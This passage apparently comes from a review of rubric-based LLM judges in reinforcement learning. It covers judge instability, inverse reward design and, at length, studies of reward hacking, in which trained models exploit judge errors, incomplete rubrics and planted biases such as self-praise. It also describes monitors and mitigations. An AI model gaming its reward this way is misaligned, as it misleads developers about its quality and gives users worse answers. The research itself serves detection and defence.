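In one paper's test of 880 items, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The loss was largest for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, at about three times the loss on the next most affected task. The coherence task remained the least stable even when the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories. The evidence for some of the paper's other findings is weaker, because two of its four claims no longer held once the analysis allowed for similarities between models from the same company.

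*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) also tested whether judges respond to real changes in meaning. The judges read a record of an agent's actions and a written safety policy, then called the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. Three people checked that the reworded policies were equivalent to the original. Rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of those that changed when the same input was repeated. For three of the four main judges, the most disruptive edit was moving an exception into a separate section at the start of the policy.

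Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones, but their figures suggest that real changes have a much larger effect. Cosmetic changes are still a problem for training because, in the worst case, a developer who moves an exception to tidy up the policy could change about one verdict in eleven.

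Between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts came from equivalent rewordings in clear cases, where people's strict and lenient labels agreed. This share would probably be higher in ordinary use, because Weng and colleagues tested equal numbers of clear and ambiguous cases, but only about 10% of cases in the source dataset are ambiguous.

The four main judges were small, inexpensive models. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than on identical repeats. Of its changes, 31% fell into the same unreasonable category, but these may be ordinary noise. Better judges might therefore solve much of the paraphrase problem, though the evidence comes from one model on a few hundred cases.

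Even the numbers attached to a rubric's levels can affect the verdict. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reverses the numbering but keeps the descriptions, so that "easy to read" might change from level 5 to level 1. After the scores were converted back to the original scale, agreement was lower in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and in 30 of them the drop exceeded the study's threshold of 0.02. The judges apparently rely partly on the expectation that higher numbers are better.

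*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that the text of a rubric predicts a judge's marks better than chance, without any information about the response. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so this isn't necessarily a fault. For example, most summaries will fail an item that requires every rare side effect to be listed, whoever judges them.

Replacing the judge can matter more than rewording the text. Weng and colleagues combined their measures into a stability score with a maximum of 1. Judges scored between 0.03 and 0.70 on the same benchmark. A developer who switches models to save money may therefore also change how much the reward depends on the policy's wording.

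Human readers don't provide a single standard for calibrating a judge model. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares language models with three examiners who marked essays for the Thai bar exam. A model's correlation with human marks varied by up to 0.25 depending on which examiner's marks were treated as correct. Without access to the official answer, the models agreed with one another more than the examiners did (0.47 against 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study covers only three questions on one area of law, but it shows that judge models can agree about cases that divide qualified people.

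### A definition or a clue

A reader can treat a specification as the definition of success or as evidence of what its author wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) take the second approach to numerical rewards. They argue that an agent should interpret a reward function in light of the situations its designer had in mind.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out the assumption formally. The designer has a true reward $r^*$ in mind and chooses a proxy reward $\tilde{r}$ that leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment $M$. The agent can then apply Bayes' rule:

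$$P(r^* \mid \tilde{r}, M) \propto P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*, M)\, P(r^*)$$

The same reasoning can apply to a written criterion. Suppose the author of a rubric has seen only trials with a fixed dose and writes "State the dose as a single number." The model then has to summarise a trial where the dose depends on body weight. If the criterion defines success, the summary must give one number, which will be wrong for many patients.

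If the reader treats the criterion as evidence of what its author wants, the author may want patients to know their dose, or may want a single number whatever the circumstances. If the first explanation starts with a probability of 0.9, it stays at 0.9, because when every dose is fixed, the author is equally likely to write this criterion under either explanation. The summary should therefore probably explain how the dose varies with weight.

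The criterion would be stronger evidence for the second explanation if the author had already seen doses that depend on weight. Suppose an author who wants patients to know their dose (the first explanation) would then write it with probability 0.1, and one who insists on a single number (the second) with probability 0.8. The probability of the first explanation falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.08), or about 0.53. The reader can now be much less sure what to do, because the author wrote the same sentence in a different context.

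Treating the text as evidence of what its author wants requires assumptions about what authors usually want, and a reader with the wrong assumptions may reinterpret an instruction that the author meant literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the remaining uncertainty about what the author wants to make the agent plan cautiously in new environments. Treating the text as a definition is easier to check, but it requires the author to foresee every case.

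GRPO maximises whatever number it receives, so in ordinary training only the judge can treat the rubric as evidence of what its author wanted. A judge told to apply each criterion literally would penalise the summary that explains how the dose varies, but could accept it if told to consider each criterion's purpose.

### Whose words count

Even a judge who understands an author perfectly may give the wrong reward for someone else. A doctor and a patient could both ask for a "readable" summary and want different texts. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, respond by building a separate verbal reward model for each person:

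1. The person explains whether several examples of an agent's behaviour fit a value, such as respect.
2. A language model suggests which features the person seems to care about, along with some alternatives, and the person responds.
3. The system finds the example it is least sure about and asks the person to explain that one too.
4. The language model reads the whole conversation and labels new behaviour as respectful or disrespectful. The reward is 1 if "respectful" is the more probable label and 0 otherwise.

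In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent behaved respectfully while picking apples on a small grid, where each agent owned one orchard. Between them, they based their judgements on 12 different features. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. Only two participants used the same set. Agreement among the participants on 50 test cases was 0.336, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

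The individual verbal models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases) of 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the discussion of features. A small neural network trained on everyone's labels together reached 48%, about the same as guessing, so a single standard of respect evidently didn't fit this group.

Nine people then judged moral dilemmas involving a self-driving car. They agreed more, with a score of 0.460, and the neural network trained on all their labels reached 77%, compared with 65% for the individual verbal models. Individual models therefore seem most useful when people disagree and there are few examples of each person's judgements.

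All the participants were from one university, and even in the first study the verbal models were wrong about a third of the time. Each person's reward still depended on how the same judge, GPT-3.5, interpreted their words. Several participants also changed their idea of respect after reading the system's suggestions, so their final definitions were partly a response to the language model. Blair and colleagues see this reflection as a benefit, since people often work out what they want only when they meet new cases. But another model might have suggested different features and led the same person to a different definition.

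Separate reward models also don't determine how one policy should serve everyone. If a hospital can send only one version of a summary, it still has to choose between patients who want everyday words and those who want brevity. Blair and colleagues suggest social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, as a possible way to make that choice.

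## How trained policies exploit rubrics and judges

A model trained on a rubric can earn a higher reward while its responses get no better, or even get worse, by the standards the developers intended. This is called reward hacking. It can happen because the judge credits a response for a criterion it doesn't meet, or because the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric omits something that matters.

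Suppose the model writes two new trial summaries, scored with the same weights as before: 1.0 for accuracy, 0.7 for side effects and 0.3 for readability. Summary H is accurate and easy to read, but its only sentence on side effects is "Like all medicines, this drug can have side effects." The judge wrongly marks the side-effects criterion as met, so H gets a reward of 1.00 instead of 0.65. Summary K is accurate, lists the side effects and uses everyday words, but it also includes two pages of general health advice. The judge correctly marks every criterion as met, so K also gets 1.00. The rubric is incomplete because it has no criterion for relevance.

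Let $r$ be the reward from the training judge, $r^\circ$ the reward from a judge that applies the same rubric without mistakes, and $q$ the response's real quality on the same scale. The reward then overstates the quality by

$$r - q = (r - r^\circ) + (r^\circ - q)$$

A better judge reduces the first difference, but only a better rubric reduces the second.

### How judge errors grow during training

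Mahmoud and colleagues measured judge error by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They ran each experiment with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided reference judgements and was not used in training. On responses from the original model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

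Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

A judge's accuracy before training can be a poor guide to its accuracy later, because training reinforces the responses that the judge overrates. Training a larger model didn't help. With the weak judge in medicine, the share of wrongly credited criteria rose by about 25 percentage points whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

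Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause, so the percentages here are approximate. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited the response with stating something it only implied or left out, as with summary H. In most of the rest, the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the exact claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but the causes occurred in similar proportions.

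The model trained with the weak judge improved overall. Its score on HealthBench rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The paper reports that the model lost a quarter of its gain, but by these scores it lost about a fifth. With the strong judge, the score at step 450 was 31.6%. The weak judge's reward kept rising throughout, so the developers could not tell from it that they should stop at step 200.

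The paper also proposes a way to decide when to stop without consulting a panel. The model writes responses with the rubric $\rho$ in its prompt, and the researchers measure how probable it finds the same responses without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the average difference per token:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \rho)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \rho)}{|y|}\right]$$

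The gap approaches 0 from below as the model learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of responses that the original model writes with the rubric in its prompt. In all four runs, the gap was closest to 0 within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. These responses are a good target, since they earned the original model a panel reward of 0.75 in medicine, while the model trained with the weak judge never got above 0.38 without the rubric in its prompt. However, the gap can't reveal anything that the rubric leaves out.

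### A better score and a worse answer

To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare the original model's answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the model trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The paper's table of results leaves out ties and gives about 86% and 82% instead, but the preference reverses either way.

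The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' contents may explain this. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

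This explanation is plausible but untested. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and suggest changing the weights or adding negative criteria as the next experiment.

### Is judgement without a rubric a fair standard?

The judges without rubrics still had detailed instructions. Their prompt listed five qualities to rate, told them to pay special attention to factual correctness, and said to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter answer with none. That comparison nearly describes how training changed the answers, so the instructions may account for part of the result.

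The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors, not the proportion of claims that were wrong. An answer with one error in 20 claims would score about 5, while one with three errors in 60 claims would score about 3, although 5% of the claims are wrong in both. When the model met more of the "include" criteria on a given prompt, its answers tended to have more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of false claims hardly changed (−0.01). Whether a longer answer with the same error rate is worse depends on how useful the extra claims are to the patient and how serious the extra errors are.

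Human experts checked the panel's marks on individual criteria, where the judges did reasonably well. The experts didn't compare whole answers, so their checks didn't settle the question.

The same three models judged the answers with and without the rubrics, so a difference between judges can't explain the reversal. Without a rubric, all three preferred the original model, even though language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, which would have helped the trained model.

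The effect was much weaker on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and "avoid" criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. When judges compared answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on about 57% of prompts, excluding ties, but the trained model was clearly better by the physicians' criteria. The experiments therefore show that training made the answers longer and less focused in ways the rubrics barely penalised. Clinicians would need to compare whole answers to find out whether they had become worse for patients.

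### Planting a known bias in the judge

It is hard to trace reward hacking to a particular bias, because a judge may have many biases and nobody knows all of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases on purpose. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the response against the rubric and another checks for a particular irrelevant feature. The training reward is

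$$r_{\text{biased}} = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the model starts to pursue the bonus at the expense of the task.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following prompts and on health prompts. Each run rewarded one of four features: certain words, good wishes to the reader, self-praise or a fixed layout. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The researchers marked its start as the step when the biased reward had clearly diverged from the clean reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring responses.

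To explain the differences in timing, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. This is the odds that a successful response has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. For example, if 10% of successful responses and 16% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.10/0.90)/(0.16/0.84), or about 0.58.

| Prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking |
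|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Good wishes | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

Within each set of prompts, the model exploited a bias sooner when the favoured feature was more closely associated with success. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies good answers, training makes both more common, whereas the lower clean reward works against a feature that mostly appears in bad answers. The pattern is consistent, but it comes from six runs of one small model.

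After the onset, features seem to have spread faster when the model could produce them more easily. The fixed layout spread most slowly, and Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of attempts when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features.

The bias could cancel the benefit of training. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1.

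Comparing answers without a rubric may also favour hacked models. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, the model trained on instructions with the self-praise bias scored 10.5. The model trained without a planted bias scored only 8.5, although it was much better at following instructions (33.3 against 23.7 on a separate test). Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences that the hacked models had learned to satisfy.

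CHERRL's clean reward also comes from a language model, so it lacks the planted bias but may have others. A fixed bonus of 0.5 is also simpler, and probably larger, than most natural biases. The order in which the model found the biases is therefore more likely to apply elsewhere than the exact steps at which it found them.

The researchers also built an agent that looks for hacking in samples from the training log, without access to the clean reward or the planted bias. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by a total of 120 steps across the six cases, compared with 198 for a general coding agent using the same underlying model. Two simpler monitors each missed three of the six cases. Every run contained hacking, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

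### Stronger judges and changing rubrics

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy for judge error. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing the weak judge with the strong one cut the fall in the overall rating from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining decline is consistent with an incomplete rubric, which a better judge can't repair. Strong judges are also expensive to run on every response.

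Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the cheap judge and vary which criteria count. At each training step, the procedure ignores a random selection of the criteria. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

This is the usual weighted sum with an added factor $m_k$, which is 1 if criterion $k$ counts at this step and 0 otherwise. All the responses in a GRPO group share the same selection of criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns credit only some of the time, while a response that is better on many criteria usually keeps its advantage.

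GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models' answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the trained models' answers to new prompts. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with dropout removing about half of the criteria.

| Training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
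| Science, dropout | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, stopping the ordinary run near its peak, around step 200, would have given a score about ten points higher than the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't tell when to stop training. Removing too many criteria also does harm. When 60% were removed, the medical average fell to 27.7%, below the result with the full rubric.

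Most of these comparisons use a single run. Yang and colleagues ran dropout twice on medical prompts with the 4-billion-parameter model. The runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the full rubric, so the largest medical gain in the paper, three points, disappeared in the second run. The seven-point gain in science is larger than the difference between those two runs, but it comes from one run.

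A variant called block dropout removes similarly worded criteria together. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each is removed independently with a 50% chance, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. Removing them as a block raises this to 50%. In single runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, block dropout improved on ordinary dropout by 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

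Rubric Dropout mainly addresses judge error. With the larger model, it reduced the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. It can't add a missing criterion, so summary K would get full marks whichever criteria were selected. It also always keeps at least three criteria, so it would leave the three-item trial rubric unchanged. The rubrics in these experiments averaged nearly 30 criteria.

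### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps in a rubric before any training takes place. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious fault.
2. A judge confirms that the fault is real and substantially lowers the quality.
3. Another model revises the rubric so that the response no longer gets full marks.
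4. A reviewer checks that the revision catches the fault and preserves the other valid criteria.

The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one of the paper's examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris. A response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the system adds a criterion about location.

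RubricArmor mainly addresses incomplete rubrics. Given a response like summary K, it could add a criterion against irrelevant advice. It can also prevent some judge errors by making criteria more precise. For example, "covers the side effects" might become "names each serious side effect", which would make it harder for a judge to accept summary H.

On pairs of responses in which the better one was already known, judgements using RubricArmor's rubrics were correct 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote without refinement. Accuracy was 71.7% when the system only described possible faults without writing a faulty response, so concrete examples seem to matter. The gain didn't come from much longer rubrics, since the average length on one benchmark rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria.

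Yang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three models on 2,000 prompts, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Some of its leads were small. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% to 33.6% with RubricArmor and to 32.4% with the best alternative.

RubricArmor did best on every measure that corrected for length or style, which the researchers call indirect evidence that it reduces reward hacking. These tests compare finished models, so they don't show whether quality would start to fall with more training. The system can repair only the faults that its own models recognise, and in the second step the judge can introduce a bad criterion by mistake.

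### Does learning from text avoid reward hacking?

Luo and colleagues claim that their feedback-conditional policy, which learns from written feedback instead of scores, avoids "the risk of reward hacking". Their evidence is the experiment in which GRPO earned higher scores from GPT-5-nano without being more accurate.

This suggests that GRPO learned to raise the judge's scores in ways unrelated to correctness. But a judge can give higher scores for clearer explanations as well as for empty polish, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between them. The feedback-conditional policy's lower scores are also unsurprising, because only GRPO trained directly on those scores. A better test would have a stronger judge or human readers evaluate both methods throughout training, on a task where the training judge makes serious mistakes.

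There is no mathematical reason to expect verbal feedback to prevent a policy from exploiting its judge. For a given piece of praise, the ideal policy favours the responses most likely to receive it, whether or not they deserve it. Suppose the original model writes summary B with probability 0.3 and summary H with probability 0.1, and the judge praises B 70% of the time and H, with its vague sentence about side effects, 90% of the time. Considering only these two summaries, the offline stage raises H's probability from 25% to 30%, because 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. After four more rounds, all online and ideal, it is about 54%, so the model has learned to prefer the worse summary even though it never saw a score.

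The offline stage alone keeps the model fairly close to the original, which limits the damage. GRPO can get similar protection from a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, or from stopping training earlier.

The case for written feedback is stronger when the rubric is incomplete. A judge who writes freely can object to the two pages of health advice in summary K, even though no criterion mentions relevance. A developer who reads "The side effects are covered" next to summary H can also see the judge's error at once.
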